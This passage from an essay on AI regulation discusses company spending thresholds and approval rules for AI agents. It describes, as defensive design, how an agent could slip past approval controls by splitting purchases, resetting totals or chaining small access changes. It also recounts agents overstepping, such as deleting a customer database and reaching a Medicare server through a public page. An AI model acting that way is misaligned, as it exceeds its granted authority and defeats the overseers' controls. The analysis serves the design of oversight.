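The obvious way around the proposal is to spread the spending over several companies. Three subsidiaries spending $900 million each would all stay below $1 billion, although their owner would spend $2.7 billion in total. American law already has ways to deal with this, such as banking's tests for whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such manoeuvres to be easy to spot among the few companies at the frontier, and they are probably right. Deciding which salaries and failed experiments count as covered research would take more work, but accountants answer similar questions for tax purposes.

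The proposal fails when another company does the distilling or fine-tuning. Suppose the laboratory publishes its student model's parameters, and a firm with an annual budget of $40 million spends $5 million removing the safeguards and adding biological data. The regulator could have made the laboratory assess the risks of publishing the parameters, but it could not then impose duties on the firm, which is far below the $1 billion threshold. The same applies to a competitor that trains on answers it bought through false accounts.

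Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for what should cover those companies. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure than in strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

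In the six cases, a company threshold would cover the developer behind the letters and the network agent. It would not cover the bank, however much the bank spent on credit scoring, or a specialised biology company, because their research doesn't aim at general abilities. The company threshold would replace the compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may still be warranted.

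### Approval that depends on the action

Under all these combinations, the network agent's developer may have tested it and published a safety framework, but the agent can still act without anyone's approval, even when it runs the command that deletes the customer database.

Chung Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, said at the November seminar that checking an agent's work only after it finishes may be too late to prevent damage, but having a person approve every step leaves little point in delegating the work, 김 reports. Chung proposed separating actions that need advance approval from those the agent can handle alone. One of the Korean bills, introduced in June, would require operators to set the scope of an agent's authority beforehand, according to 안.

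The separation matters because reviewing every action would take too much time. If the agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day. If only 1 per cent of actions need approval, review takes five hours a day, which one employee can do carefully.

An approval rule can depend on how much an action spends, what access it changes and whether anyone can undo the result. The limits below are invented for a company of this size.

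| Action | Allowed without approval | Total allowed without approval | Always needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Up to €500 per purchase | €2,000 in any 24 hours and €4,000 in any 30 days | A contract the company can't cancel |
| Changing access | One ordinary account at a time | 10 accounts in any 24 hours | Administrator rights or access for outsiders |
| Deleting data | Files with a tested backup | 1,000 files in any 24 hours | Backups, logs and anything nobody could restore |

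For spending, let a be the price of the next purchase, D the agent's unapproved spending over the past 24 hours and M its unapproved spending over the past 30 days. The agent needs approval if

a > 500, or D + a > 2,000, or M + a > 4,000

Suppose the agent tries to buy €4,800 of extra storage. A single purchase would be above €500, so it would have to ask. If it splits the order into 12 purchases of €400, each one passes the first test. If that were the only limit, the agent could buy all the storage in a few minutes without asking.

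The daily total stops it earlier. Five purchases bring D to €2,000, and a sixth would bring it to €2,400, so the agent has to ask or wait. Once the first five purchases are more than 24 hours old, it can make five more, but an eleventh would bring M to €4,400, above the 30-day limit. The agent can therefore spend at most €4,000 without asking, and a company that finds this too much can lower the limit.

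The table counts spending over any 24 hours because a limit per calendar day would let the agent spend €2,000 just before midnight and another €2,000 just after. The total also has to include every agent that works for the company, since ten agents with a limit of €2,000 each could otherwise spend €20,000 in a day. When a person approves one purchase, the totals should not reset to zero, or the agent could reset them by asking for approval of something trivial.

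Access is harder to add up. An agent might create an ordinary account, add it to a group that can read backups, and later let that group restore files to any computer. Each step looks minor, but together they give the account control over most of the network. The approval system should therefore compare what each account can do now with what it could do at the last approval, instead of judging each change alone.

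Whether an action is reversible also depends on the agent's earlier actions. A deleted database can be restored from a backup, and deleting an old backup does little harm while the database exists, but an agent that deletes both has destroyed the data for good. The system therefore has to check whether the company could still recover after each new action, given all the earlier ones. For losses that nobody can repair, the allowance without approval should be zero, because no total is safe.

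The limits should be in the payment system, the access controls and the backup software, where the agent can't change them. Ansari notes that controls outside the model can also survive fine-tuning. Telling the agent to ask first is useful, but only as long as the agent complies.

Even external controls work only if they can detect the risky action. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare server through a public reporting page, and a filter that only checked for purchases, new accounts and deletions would have classed it as an ordinary web request. A company can reduce this risk by blocking all outside systems except those on an approved list, but an agent that researches medical spending needs access to many websites. Requiring approval for particular actions also does little to reduce the risk from the biological model, because the dangerous steps happen in a laboratory that the developer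 doesn't control.

The rule on irreversible actions would require a person to approve each strike on a military target. An officer could get around this by approving a whole list of targets at once. Approval rules therefore need to limit how many irreversible actions a single approval can cover, and for strikes that limit should be one.
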